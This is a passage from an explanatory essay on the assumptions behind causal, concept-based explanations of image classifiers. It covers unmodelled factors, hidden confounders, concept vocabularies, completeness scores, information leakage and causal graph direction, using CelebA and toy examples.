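- The causal graph has the right arrows, and no unobserved factor influences two concepts at once.
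- The structural functions and the distribution over the exogenous variables are right about how individuals respond, and not merely about how often each concept occurs.
- The inverse mapping recovers the true concept values and unmodelled factors from the original input.
- The generator makes the intended changes to the input and no others that affect the classifier.
- The person who receives the explanation understands the concepts, and the causal relations between them, in the same way as the people who built the causal model.

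## Are the factors left out of the graph independent of the concepts?

The figure of 0.121 for the woman's photograph depends on two independence assumptions. The first is that the unmodelled factors w, such as background and lighting, are independent of the concepts z. The second is that the exogenous variables u are independent of one another, so no hidden cause influences two concepts at once. These assumptions are easy to confuse because neither w nor u is observed directly.

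To draw the woman as an old woman, we need the left-out factors w to be independent of the concepts z. We can then copy the background and lighting from her photograph into the new pictures. The assumption fails if we copy something that should have changed. For example, if w included smooth skin, her older self would keep it.

We need independence among the exogenous variables to work out how probable each picture is. The woman's older self has grey hair with probability 0.074 and glasses with probability 0.051, and the classifier labels her old if she has at least one of them. If grey hair and glasses are independent given her age, as Bjøru and colleagues assume, the probability that she is labelled old is 1 − 0.926 × 0.949, or 0.121. But suppose some hidden factor, such as general health, affects both how early people go grey and how early they need glasses. If everyone who needs glasses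 also goes grey, the probability drops to 0.074. If nobody has both, it rises to 0.125. The four pictures and their labels are the same in all three cases.

Some hidden causes of this kind can be detected in the data. No arrow connects grey hair and glasses in the graph, so if they were still correlated among people who are alike in age and the other modelled causes, the graph would be missing something. A hidden cause is harder to notice when the graph already has an arrow between the two concepts. In CelebA, smiling and gender are correlated, and Bjøru and colleagues drew an arrow from gender to smiling. They defend it as shorthand for a longer process, in which society's expectations shape how often men and women smile. They also consider that the correlation may come from how the photographs were selected, in which case the arrow should be removed. The photographs are consistent with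 both explanations, but changing a person's gender affects their smile only under the first.

If the graph is known, the exogenous variables are independent and every combination of values sometimes occurs, observational data determine the effects of every intervention. Without independence, the data can leave some effects undetermined. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) shows this with 2^m models, each containing m pairs of yes-or-no variables, where the two variables in a pair share a hidden cause. The models have the same graph, including which pairs share a cause, and produce the same observational data, but any two differ in the effect of at least one intervention.

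### Correlation and causation between w and z

Bjøru and colleagues assume that the unmodelled factors w are independent of the concepts z because they need p(w | do(z)) = p(w), meaning that an intervention on the concepts does not affect the unmodelled factors. If putting glasses on people also changed the lighting, a picture with glasses and the old lighting would show a situation that the intervention never produces.

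Statistical independence, p(w | z) = p(w), means that photographs with and without glasses have the same mix of lighting. It is a condition at the level of association, whereas the condition with the do-operator is at the level of intervention, and either can hold without the other.

Suppose many of the photographs come from film premieres, where women wear make-up and stand in front of a red carpet. Make-up and background are then correlated. But removing a woman's make-up does not change what is behind her, so p(w | do(z)) = p(w) still holds, and copying the background is correct.

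For the opposite case, suppose that 50 people out of 100 wear make-up, and that 40 of them have blemishes, compared with 10 of the 50 who don't wear it. Make-up hides the blemishes of three in four wearers who have them. Skin then looks smooth on 10 + 30 = 40 of the people with make-up and on 40 of those without it, so smooth skin is statistically independent of make-up. But if all 100 people wore make-up, about 88 would look smooth, and if nobody did, 50 would. A method that treated smooth skin as part of w, and copied it into the counterfactual image, would pass any test of independence and still produce the wrong image.

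The correlation in the premiere example can make the calculated probabilities of grey hair and glasses wrong, because the formula ignores w. If people who attend premieres tend to wear contact lenses, the red carpet is evidence about whether this woman would wear glasses when old, and the calculation should use it. Statistical independence rules out such correlations, so assuming it is useful for calculating the probabilities, although copying the background does not require it.

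### Leaving out grey hair

The assumption about w depends on which concepts are in the vocabulary, because w covers everything else in the photograph. The toy classifier from the beginning uses only hair colour. If the dark-haired young woman had been old, it would have labelled her old with a probability of 44%.

If we now remove grey hair from the vocabulary but keep age, hair colour becomes part of w, which then depends on age. If we make the woman old and keep w as it was, her hair stays dark and the probability is zero. But Bjøru and colleagues point out that a generator whose only concept is age may learn to add grey hair whenever it makes someone old, because the two go together in the photographs. The probability is then 1. When grey hair is a separate concept, training discourages this mistake, because a separate classifier checks each concept in the generated pictures.

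The assumption would hold if w recorded the woman's group (never grey, grey when old, or always grey) instead of her hair colour. Her group is independent of her age, and the generator could determine her hair colour from both. But the framework also requires an inverse mapping α⁻¹ that recovers w from the photograph, and a photograph of a young woman with dark hair fits two of the three groups. In this example, w can be independent of age or recoverable from the photograph, but not both. Returning grey hair to the vocabulary solves the problem, because the SCM then accounts for the uncertainty about her group.

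In the CelebA demonstration, the vocabulary for the age classifier contains five of the 40 labelled attributes, and the other 35 are formally part of w. In practice, w is the whole original photograph, which violates the independence assumption, as Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on StarGAN to overwrite every trace of the old concept values, and they checked this by looking at generated pictures. People would notice dark hair left under the grey, but they could miss faint traces that a classifier responds to.

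### Learning from the same biased data

Two properties that are unrelated in the world can still be correlated in a collection of photographs. Bjøru and colleagues trained the classifier, the generator and part of the SCM on the same collection, which is common practice. They warn that, as a result, if only one of two correlated properties is in the vocabulary, the generator may learn to change both when asked to change that one.

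Suppose, for example, that most photographs of people with glasses were taken in dim light, and that the classifier has learned to treat dim light as a sign of age but ignores glasses. When the generator adds glasses to a photograph, it also dims the light, and the label changes to "old". The explanation then lists glasses as sufficient for the change, although the dimmer light caused it. The change does reveal a bias in the classifier, but correcting how the classifier treats glasses would not remove it.

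Generators can change attributes that are correlated with the one they are meant to change. In CelebA, blond hair is correlated with being female, wearing heavy make-up and being labelled attractive. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some fast methods for generating counterfactual images change a person's gender along with their hair colour when applied to a blond-hair classifier.

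Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, measured the size of the problem on handwritten digits that they had coloured. In one version of the data, colour was random. In the second, each digit had its own narrow range of colours. The third was like the second, except that 1% of the images had a random colour. They trained three variational autoencoders on each version, used them to change the digit but not the colour, and measured how much the colour changed anyway. They also tried resampling, which means drawing the training images so that digit and colour are no longer correlated. All tests used images with random colours.

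| Training data | Resampling | Colour error after changing the digit (% of colour range) |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | No | 1.3–1.5 |
| One colour range per digit | No | 10.4–14.2 |
| One colour range per digit | Yes | 6.4–7.5 |
| The same, with 1% random colours | No | 2.7–8.5 |
| The same, with 1% random colours | Yes | 2.2–3.1 |

The random 1% made a large difference. Resampling can only repeat existing images, so it cannot supply sevens in the colour of a two if the data contain none. It also requires a label for the colour. We have no labels for anything in w, so we cannot use resampling on the factors that cause the problem here.

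Biased data also make the networks that researchers use to check generators less accurate. When Monteiro and colleagues trained such networks on the biased digits with 1% random colours, the networks read digits with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for networks trained on random colours. Resampling raised the accuracy to 96.7%. The biased networks still ranked the generators in nearly the same order, so they are more useful for comparing generators than for judging whether any of them is good enough.

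A generator trained on biased data can still be useful. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) trained generators on chest X-rays in which pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, was correlated with the patient's sex, a variable outside the modelled causal graph. Adding synthetic images from these generators improved a disease classifier's results on unbiased images at every level of bias. This suggests that the generators separated the disease from sex to some extent. But a classifier can improve while much of the bias remains, and explaining a single decision requires a cleaner separation.

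### The coin example

We don't observe w, so we can't directly test whether it is independent of z. We can only test the w that a trained encoder extracts from the input, and an encoder can pass this test while giving wrong counterfactuals.

Let z and w be independent fair coins with values 0 or 1, and let the input be x = (z, w). One encoder records w, and another records w′ = w XOR z, which is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. Whatever the value of z, the coins match half the time, so w′ is also a fair coin and independent of z. Together, z and w′ determine w, so a generator given both can reproduce x exactly.

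The two encoders disagree once we flip z and keep the recorded factor fixed:

| Original x | w | w′ | Flip z, keep w | Flip z, keep w′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Flipping z while keeping w fixed doesn't change the second coin. If w′ is kept fixed instead, the second coin always flips too, because the two coins must still match if they matched before and differ if they differed before. If the explained model returns the second coin, the probability that flipping z would have changed its output is therefore 0 with the first encoder and 1 with the second. Both encoders reproduce every input perfectly and pass every test of independence.

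In photographs, for example, z could be glasses and w a smile. The second encoder would record whether the person has exactly one of the two, so putting glasses on a smiling person would remove the smile. We would notice a missing smile, but we might not notice a change in skin texture or lighting.

The difference doesn't show up in averages either. If we set z to 1 for everybody, the second coin shows 1 half the time under both encoders, so the causal concept effect of z is zero in both cases. Even the condition p(w | do(z)) = p(w) is too weak to explain a single case. If the second coin really did flip whenever z flipped, individual coins would change but their distribution in the population would stay the same. To explain one person's label, we have to assume that w stays the same for that person.

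Emadi uses the same construction to show that experiments cannot distinguish some mechanisms that give different counterfactual answers. In one mechanism, the output equals its own fair coin, and in the other it equals that coin XOR the input. Observations and every experiment that sets variables to chosen values give the same distribution of results for both. With 20 such input-output pairs, more than a million sets of counterfactual answers fit the same results.

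The coin example depends on the coin being fair. If w showed 1 only 30% of the time, w′ would show 1 in 30% of cases when z is 0 and in 70% when z is 1, and a test would detect the dependence. Image generators still have the same problem. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) considers generators that build their output from several independent numbers drawn from a bell curve. Plotted together, draws of these numbers form a cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation. A generator could therefore leave the numbers unchanged for a young person and rotate them for an old one. It would fit the data equally well, and the numbers would still be independent of age, but making a young person old would produce a different picture than it would without the rotation. The argument holds even with unlimited data, a known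 graph and no hidden common causes.

They also prove that the data determine the counterfactuals if the output is a single number that always increases with a single exogenous variable, given smooth functions and no hidden common causes. To see why the direction matters, suppose u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is u with treatment and u − 1 without it. A patient whose outcome was −0.1 without treatment has u = 0.9, so their outcome with treatment would have been 0.9. If the outcome without treatment is −u instead, the data look the same, but this patient has u = 0.1 and their outcome with treatment would have been 0.1. Requiring the outcome to increase with u in both conditions excludes the second version. This result could help with a concept measured on a scale, but the unmodelled factors of a photograph are not a single number.

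### Penalties, sensitivity analysis and experiments

One way to make w independent of the concepts is to add a penalty during training. A second network learns to predict the concepts from w, and the encoder's loss increases when those predictions are accurate. Ordinary training has no such penalty, and Monteiro and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that a conditional variational autoencoder's code is independent of the concepts or equal to the true exogenous variable. *DiConStruct* (2024) also requires independence for valid explanations, but among the learned exogenous variables.

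A penalty can remove obvious leaks, such as hair colour in a code that should not contain it. But w′ in the coin example would incur no penalty, because nobody can guess z from it. A penalty may also do damage when a correlation is harmless. In the premiere example, the true background is correlated with make-up, so an encoder that has to make w independent of make-up must discard or scramble part of the background. The generator may then fill in the missing part by changing the background along with the make-up.

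Researchers can ask how far a hidden common cause could move the answer, instead of trying to enforce the right one. The simplest calculation uses Manski bounds. Suppose that 60 of 100 photographs show women, 40 of whom smile. If a hidden cause may link gender and smiling in any way, we don't know how many of the 40 men would have smiled as women. If everybody had been a woman, between 40 and 80 people would have smiled. The bounds are always correct, but they are so wide that the range for the effect of a yes-or-no concept on a yes-or-no outcome always includes zero.

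Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, look for image generators that differ within this range. They tested this on digits whose background colour shared a hidden cause with the digit. Standard generators reproduced the bias in the data. A causal generator designed for hidden common causes came closer to the truth, but training it from different random starting points gave almost the same answer each time, although the bounds allowed many others. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right. Chen and colleagues represent the hidden cause as a set of clusters and vary how sharply the model assigns each image to one, which produces generators that fit the data about equally well but predict different results for interventions. A wide spread in these predictions shows that an answer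 is uncertain, but a narrow spread does not show that it is reliable, because the procedure may miss some compatible answers.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a more direct search. After training one model, they train a second to fit the data equally well while giving counterfactuals as different as possible from the first model's. In a case where, in theory, the data determine the counterfactuals, the second model's fit worsened as soon as its counterfactuals began to differ. In a case where the data do not determine them, the fit stayed good until the difference was about as large as the typical change caused by the intervention itself, so the first model's counterfactuals could have been entirely wrong. This would be a useful test for concept-based explanations, since it could show that an explanation is unreliable even when the true counterfactuals are unknown. However, it takes the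 graph as given and assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and it may miss a difference that exists if the second model is weak.

Experiments deal with hidden common causes better than any calculation. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues that hidden causes could explain almost any correlation we observe, and that people overcome this by testing their theories on the world. For example, a photographer could decide at random who wears glasses. Glasses would then be unrelated to lighting, background and health, so nothing in the photographs would lead a generator trained on them to merge glasses with those factors. The digit experiment suggests that even a small share of randomised photographs could help a great deal. But nobody can randomise age, and randomising glasses does nothing about a hidden cause shared by gender and smiling. As the coin example shows, randomised data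 also leave open what would have happened in each individual case.

Uncertainty remains because we never see the same case under both conditions. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), a review, calls statements about how the exogenous factors in the two conditions are related "in principle unfalsifiable and untestable" for this reason. For some concepts we can come close to seeing both conditions, for example by photographing someone with glasses and again a few seconds later without them, assuming that nothing else changed in between. Such pairs would rule out the second encoder in the coin example, because the smile would still be there. Monteiro and colleagues mention that real pairs of this kind can make a generative model identifiable. Such pairs are practical for glasses, make-up and hair dye, but photographs of a person at 25 and at 60 would differ in much more than age.

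## Does the vocabulary include what the model actually uses?

Bjøru and colleagues explain a label by changing some concepts and copying the unmodelled factors w into the new picture. Their explanations therefore can't mention anything in w, even if the classifier responds mostly to w. A vocabulary is sufficient for an explanation if it contains the concepts whose change makes the model assign a different label.

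A vocabulary can be sufficient without describing the whole input. The toy classifier from the beginning responds only to hair colour, so a vocabulary whose only concept is grey hair is sufficient, even though it leaves out the face, the clothes and the background. A vocabulary of a hundred concepts is still insufficient if the classifier responds to something that none of them describes.

A vocabulary that predicts the output well can also be insufficient. Suppose a classifier is meant to recognise ships, but labels a photograph "ship" whenever it contains water. We try it on 100 photographs:

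| Photographs | Hull | Water | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Yes | Yes | Ship |
| 2 | Yes | No | Other |
| 2 | No | Yes | Ship |
| 48 | No | No | Other |

The presence of a hull correctly predicts the model's label for 96 of the 100 photographs. But painting out the hull changes no label, while replacing the water with dry land changes every label of "ship". The hull predicts the label because it usually appears with water. If our vocabulary contains only parts of ships, we can predict the labels almost perfectly without finding any change that would alter them.

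### Five concepts for a face

Bjøru and colleagues chose concepts by how strongly they correlated with the classifier's predictions, which would also have selected the hull. Their own interventions show that this criterion is weak. Glasses and make-up correlated with the predicted age strongly enough to be included, yet adding glasses or removing make-up almost never changed the label.

The vocabulary was still sufficient for most people, because it included age, and making young people look old nearly always changed their label. But the generator changes skin, eyes and chin together when it changes age, so we can't tell which sign of age the classifier responds to.

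A stronger requirement would be that nothing outside the vocabulary can change the label while the concepts stay the same. The five concepts almost certainly fail it. When Bjøru and colleagues made young people old but left their hair and glasses alone, the label changed in 96.6% of cases, but not for the woman whose photograph gave 0.121. Unless fewer than 3.4% of these people shared her gender, make-up, hair and glasses, the classifier gave different labels to pictures with identical concept values. Something else in her picture, perhaps the shape of her face, made the difference. The figure of 0.121 can still be right, because the new pictures preserve that feature, but no explanation in these five concepts can include it.

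### Completeness scores

Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score in 2020 to measure whether a set of concepts leaves anything out. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which computes concept scores from the activations in one layer of a network and trains a decoder to turn the scores back into activations. The network's remaining layers then compute a label from the decoder's output. If the labels are still accurate, the concepts count as complete.

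Yeh and colleagues measured accuracy against the correct labels. This is a problem when explaining a model that makes mistakes, because concepts that account for the mistakes do not raise the score. Kůr and colleagues instead measured how well the concepts reproduce the model's own outputs.

Let A(x) be the activations in the chosen layer and g the layers after it, so that h(x) = g(A(x)). An encoder computes the concept scores C(x) from the activations, and a decoder D tries to recover the activations from the scores. RMSE stands for the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between two functions over some distribution of inputs. The model completeness error is

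MCE = inf_η RMSE(h, η∘C)

or the smallest error that any function η could achieve in calculating the model's output from the concept scores. ("Inf" means the lowest value that the error can approach.) An error of zero means that the scores contain all the information needed.

Nobody can try every function η, but Kůr and colleagues prove that

MCE ≤ RMSE(h, g∘D∘C) ≤ L · RMSE(A, D∘C)

The error on the right is the reconstruction error, which is easy to measure. The first inequality holds because decoding the scores and running the remaining layers is one possible choice of η, and the best choice does at least as well. The second holds because a change in the activations changes the output of the remaining layers by at most L times as much. If L is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the completeness error is at most 0.3.

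Kůr and colleagues checked the bounds on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five methods to extract 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The bounds always held but were loose. The error after decoding was about a quarter of its upper limit in one layer and a tenth in another, mainly because the reconstruction errors lay in directions that have little effect on the remaining layers. A large reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a concept is missing.

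A small completeness error is poor evidence that the vocabulary is causally sufficient, because the definition allows η to be any function that fits the observed outputs, whether or not the model computes anything like it. If we count "ship" as 1 and "other" as 0, the completeness error for the ship classifier is 0.5 with no concepts and about 0.2 with only the hull. If every ship in the collection were at sea and no other photograph contained water, the hull would reduce the error to zero.

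Exact reconstruction of the activations is a stronger condition, since the scores then contain everything that the remaining layers receive. But calling each of the network's activations a concept meets this condition trivially, with both errors at zero. The theorem applies to numbers computed from activations and doesn't establish that a number called "hull" represents hulls. Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of the concepts needs separate evaluation.

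### Erasing the whole vocabulary

Intervening on the concepts is more informative than predicting from them. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) propose erasing every concept in the vocabulary from the model's representation of an image and checking whether the prediction changes. A vocabulary is better if the prediction changes for a larger share of images. If the model still classifies an image as a deer after all the concepts are erased, it must be using something outside the vocabulary.

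The test requires access to the activations of the model being explained. Canizales and colleagues represent each concept as a direction in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. They translate the explained model's activations into CLIP's space, remove the concept directions, translate the result back, and use the explained model's last layer to compute a label.

The initial vocabulary had about 13,000 common words from image captions. Removing words without a clear meaning of their own, near-duplicates, and words too similar to the class names left 1,500. The search for explanations becomes slow with large vocabularies, so the next step was to look for a smaller one that still passed the test.

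When the explained model was CLIP itself, classifying pictures of animals and objects, the result depended heavily on how the concepts were erased. Erasing the 50 words with the strongest average activation changed the prediction for 87.5% of images with one method and for fewer than half with the other two. Erasing 150 of these words changed at least 75% of predictions with all three methods. When the words were instead the most frequent ones in captions, erasing 150 changed fewer than 37.5% of predictions with two of the methods, and reaching 75% required erasing 650.

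The comparison between strongly activated and frequent words is good evidence that the choice of words matters. The absolute figures are harder to interpret, because removing 150 directions from CLIP's 512-dimensional space can destroy almost a third of it, including information about things that no word in the vocabulary describes. Erasing the same number of random directions would show how much of the effect comes from general damage to the space.

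Translating activations between models also distorts them. Canizales and colleagues measured how strongly the activations of VGG19, an older classifier, represented horns in some test images. The strength was 0.99 originally, 0.44 after translation into CLIP and back with nothing erased, and still 0.28 after they erased horns. One of the three erasure methods often changed VGG19's predictions before any concept had been erased, so they stopped using it for that model.

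If predictions don't change when every concept in the vocabulary is erased, we should suspect that a concept is missing or that the erasure was incomplete. If they do change, the concepts can together affect the output, but the model may also use others that the vocabulary lacks. For example, if a classifier requires both a hull and water, a vocabulary with "hull" but not "water" would pass this test, because erasing "hull" is enough to change the prediction.

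In some explanations, the words seem to stand in for something else. For satellite images that CLIP correctly classified as annual crops, two of the five most widely applicable explanations were "fairy" and "coal". One of the five for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". CLIP may have learned strange associations. The direction for "sausage" may also overlap with a shape or colour that the vocabulary has no word for.

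### Concept scores that carry extra information

A missing concept can also hide in the score of another. Suppose a network scores photographs for grey hair as follows:

| Grey hair | Wrinkles | Score for grey hair |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| No | No | 0.1 |

The network detects grey hair perfectly if scores above 0.5 count as "yes", but the exact score also indicates whether the person has wrinkles. If the label "old" depends only on wrinkles, a later stage of the network can predict the label from the grey-hair score. When a concept score carries information beyond its concept, this is called information leakage.

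Leakage makes completeness scores misleading. If grey hair and wrinkles are independent and each occurs in half the photographs, the completeness error for the label is zero when we use the exact concept scores, but 0.5, the worst possible, when we use only whether each concept is present. Kůr and colleagues allow a concept's representation to contain much more than whether the concept is present, and any of this information can lower their completeness error.

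Researchers have mostly studied leakage in concept bottleneck models, which compute a score for each named concept and then calculate the output from these scores. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measure it with mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept with true value c and score ĉ, and a correct label y, the leakage about the label is

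max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. In the example above, true hair colour tells us nothing about the label and the score tells us everything, so leakage has its maximum value of 1. A similar measure compares how much the scores reveal about one another with how much the true concepts do.

Parisini and colleagues used five data sets to test what happens when concepts are missing. One of them, CUB, contains photographs of birds from 200 species, described by 112 yes-or-no concepts such as black wings. A classifier given the true values of all the concepts identified every species correctly. When the researchers removed a significant fraction of the concepts, its accuracy fell to 83.6%.

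For each data set, they then trained bottleneck models with complete and incomplete sets of concepts, placing low, medium or high weight on getting the concepts right. In 14 of the 15 combinations of data set and weight, the models with incomplete sets leaked more. These models evidently made up for the missing concepts by storing information in the scores of the remaining ones. Parisini and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. On CUB, these models identified species about as accurately with only 10% of the concepts as with all of them. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the named concepts are the ones a model uses.

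### Is leakage harmful?

A model may use information that its concept vocabulary leaves out. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may store clues about this in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects a wrong grade would then also overwrite those clues, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

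Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) disagrees in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. He argues that concept sets are nearly always incomplete in practice, and that a model without leakage must then be inaccurate. He trained models on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model with 500 additional unlabelled activations, through which information could leak, identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to prevent leakage. The two models recognised the 22 concepts almost equally well.

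He calls leakage benign if the leaked information makes up for what the concepts lack, and if the information about each named concept stays in the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects that concept. He concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the concept set is incomplete. But they became responsive again when training included a penalty for predicting the wrong label after all the concepts had been corrected. The 73.3% model was trained with this penalty.

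Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used to identify a species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of the five with the model without leakage, about as many as two models without leakage shared when trained from different starting points (4.45). Without the penalty, only about two were shared. He concludes that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way as a model that people consider interpretable, and that critics should define "interpretability" before saying that leakage destroys it.

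The comparison is good evidence that the leaky model relies on the named concepts, but weak evidence that it relies on little else. Together, 500 small weights can matter a great deal, and the accuracy difference of almost 26 percentage points suggests that they do. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete set of concepts. But if a model's output depends only on the 22 concepts, they fully account for that output, including its mistakes, even though they don't fully account for the bird's species.

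Both sides agree that models trained with incomplete concept sets either lose accuracy or use information from outside the set. If this leakage is benign, we can still trust an answer about what happens when a named concept changes. But benign leakage does not make the vocabulary sufficient, because a search through the 22 concepts will miss any label that depends on the other 500 activations.

Bjøru and colleagues give concepts yes-or-no values, so a score cannot carry extra information in its decimals. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found in *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for bottleneck models, that graded scores leak more of this information than yes-or-no values, although models restricted to yes or no are often less accurate and harder to train.

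### Letting a machine find the concepts

Instead of fixing the vocabulary in advance, researchers can have a program search for concepts. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026) built a system for this called *OCCAM*, which needs only to query the classifier. It works in four steps:

1. A language model that accepts images lists concepts that it finds in a photograph, with no fixed vocabulary.
2. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to each concept. If it can't find any, OCCAM discards the concept.
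3. An inpainting model removes one concept at a time and fills the gap with plausible background.
4. The classifier runs on each edited photograph, and OCCAM records how far its confidence in the original label has fallen.

OCCAM stores the results for many photographs in a database, so people can ask which concepts matter most for a whole class. It could reveal that the ship classifier uses water even if nobody had suspected this, provided that water appeared in the language model's output. This is an advantage over a fixed list of ship parts.

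The design still excludes many concepts. Dim lighting, age and image quality have no outline to cut out. OCCAM also only removes things already in the picture, so it could not show that adding grey hair to the young woman would make the classifier label her old. And because it removes concepts one at a time, it can miss those that substitute for each other. If a classifier labels a picture "ship" when it detects either a hull or a funnel, removing only one from a picture with both doesn't change the label, so both appear irrelevant. Canizales and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for the smallest sets of concepts that change a prediction when erased together.

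Large drops in confidence also need careful interpretation. In one example, Russo and colleagues found that removing "parrot", "macaw" or "plumage" greatly reduced a classifier's confidence that a picture showed a certain kind of bird, while removing the beak or eye had little effect. They take this to mean that the classifier relies on high-level cues. However, removing the parrot removes most of the evidence at once, so almost any classifier that recognises parrots would give this result. OCCAM records how much of the image each concept covers, which makes it possible to compare concepts of similar size.

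A sparse autoencoder instead looks for concepts inside the model. It is a network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. People name each feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, so the method can find features that nobody would have thought to list, such as one for a particular kind of background blur. Alshami and colleagues found that bottleneck models based on sparse autoencoders discovered more coherent concepts than other models that learn concepts without labels, and that their features were less likely to mix several meanings.

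Kůr and colleagues' theorem covers sparse autoencoders, so a small reconstruction error guarantees that the features preserve most of the information behind the output. But that error is an average, and the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild may be what decided an unusual case. Features can also be misnamed. One that responds to water may be called "ship" if the images that activate it most all show ships. And a feature can be present in the activations without affecting the output, so researchers have to change it and run the rest of the model to see whether the output changes. None of these checks is possible if the model's owner only lets researchers query it.

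### When the search finds nothing

If changing something outside the vocabulary alters the label even once, the model uses something the vocabulary leaves out. Finding no such change is weaker evidence that the vocabulary is complete. Suppose that an unlisted property decides the label in 1% of photographs. If we test 100 photographs chosen at random, we have a 37% chance of seeing no such case. With 300, the chance falls to 5%. The test also covers only photographs like those in the sample and changes that our tools can make. For example, a classifier might label everyone with a hospital wristband as old, but no number of celebrity photographs would reveal this if none of the celebrities wore one.

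We can check for a missing concept without first naming it by grouping photographs that have the same concept values and looking for groups in which the model gives different labels. In the ship example, the model labels 48 photographs with a hull "ship" but not the other two, and anyone who looked at those two would notice that the ships are in dry dock. If the concept labels are correct, a group with differing labels proves that the vocabulary omits something that affects the output.

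The check fails if the stand-in is perfect, because then no group has mixed labels. It also becomes impractical as the vocabulary grows. Five yes-or-no concepts divide the photographs into at most 32 groups, but CelebA's 40 attributes allow about a trillion combinations for some 200,000 photographs. Many photographs would then share their combination with no other, leaving nothing to compare them with.

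People usually choose concepts they expect to matter. Canizales and colleagues call the choice of vocabulary an open problem and list several common sources, including attributes people have already labelled, suggestions from language models, and the guidelines that dermatologists, radiologists and birders use. Such guidelines make an explanation easy for an expert to understand. But they describe how experts recognise a disease or a bird, and a model trained only to get the labels right may use a different method. If it does, the expert's concepts will often still correlate with its output, and the explanation will make the model seem to work more like the expert than it does.

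Canizales and colleagues could find "sea" in an explanation for ships because they started from general words rather than a list of ship parts. They also suggest adapting vocabularies to their audiences, for instance by using simpler concepts in schools. That makes sense once someone knows what the model responds to, but a vocabulary chosen for its readers is a poor starting point for finding that out.

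## Can data show that the graph and its functions are right?

After choosing their concepts, researchers need a causal graph to connect them and a structural function for each one. Data can rule out some graphs but usually leave more than one possible. Even with the right graph, different structural functions can fit the data equally well and still give different answers about what would have happened to a particular person.

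### Which way does an arrow point?

In the toy population from the beginning, half the people are young, and 10% of young people and 50% of old people have grey hair. Out of 100 people, we would count:

| | Grey hair | Dark hair |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 5 | 45 |
| Old | 25 | 25 |

A simulation with an arrow from age to hair first makes half the people old, then gives grey hair to 10% of the young and 50% of the old. A simulation with the arrow reversed first gives grey hair to 30% of people, then makes 83% of the grey-haired and 36% of the others old. Both produce the same table, so we could not determine which arrow is right, however many photographs we had.

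The direction matters when we intervene. If everyone dyed their hair grey, 50% of people would be old if age affects hair, but 83% would be if hair affects age. Had the dark-haired young woman been old, the toy classifier would have labelled her old with 44% probability if age affects hair, and zero if it doesn't. We know the right direction because dyeing hair doesn't age anyone, not because of anything in the photographs.

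Adding glasses to the data helps a little. Grey-haired people in the toy population wear glasses more often than others, but among people of the same age, hair and glasses are unrelated. Three graphs imply this pattern:

- Age affects both hair and glasses.
- Hair affects age, and age affects glasses.
- Glasses affect age, and age affects hair.

If hair and glasses both affected age, we would expect the opposite pattern. They would be unrelated in the whole population but related among people of the same age. For example, if people could become old only through grey hair or glasses, every old person with dark hair would have to wear glasses. We can use the photographs to rule out this graph, but not to tell which of the three graphs in the list is right.

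Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. According to *Causal Structure Learning*, if all relationships are linear and the noise is normally distributed, observational data can generally narrow the graph down only to this class, even when there are no hidden common causes.

The review describes the PC algorithm (named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour), a well-known method for finding the class. The algorithm first connects every pair of variables. It then removes the connection between any two variables that are independent, either outright or among cases that have the same values for some of the other variables. Next, it finds where two unconnected variables both affect a third, which gives the direction of those arrows, and works out which other directions follow.

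The PC algorithm assumes that the graph has no loops, that there are no hidden common causes, and that no variables are independent in the data by coincidence. The last assumption, called faithfulness, fails in the earlier example of make-up and blemishes. Make-up affected how smooth skin looked but was unrelated to smoothness in the data, so the algorithm would remove the connection between them.

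Under stronger assumptions, observational data can determine the direction of every arrow. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, mention a case in which such data determine the whole model: the variables are continuous, the functions are linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve, and there are no hidden common causes. This could help with continuous concepts such as income, but not with the CelebA concepts, which take only the values yes and no.

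### Choosing the CelebA arrows

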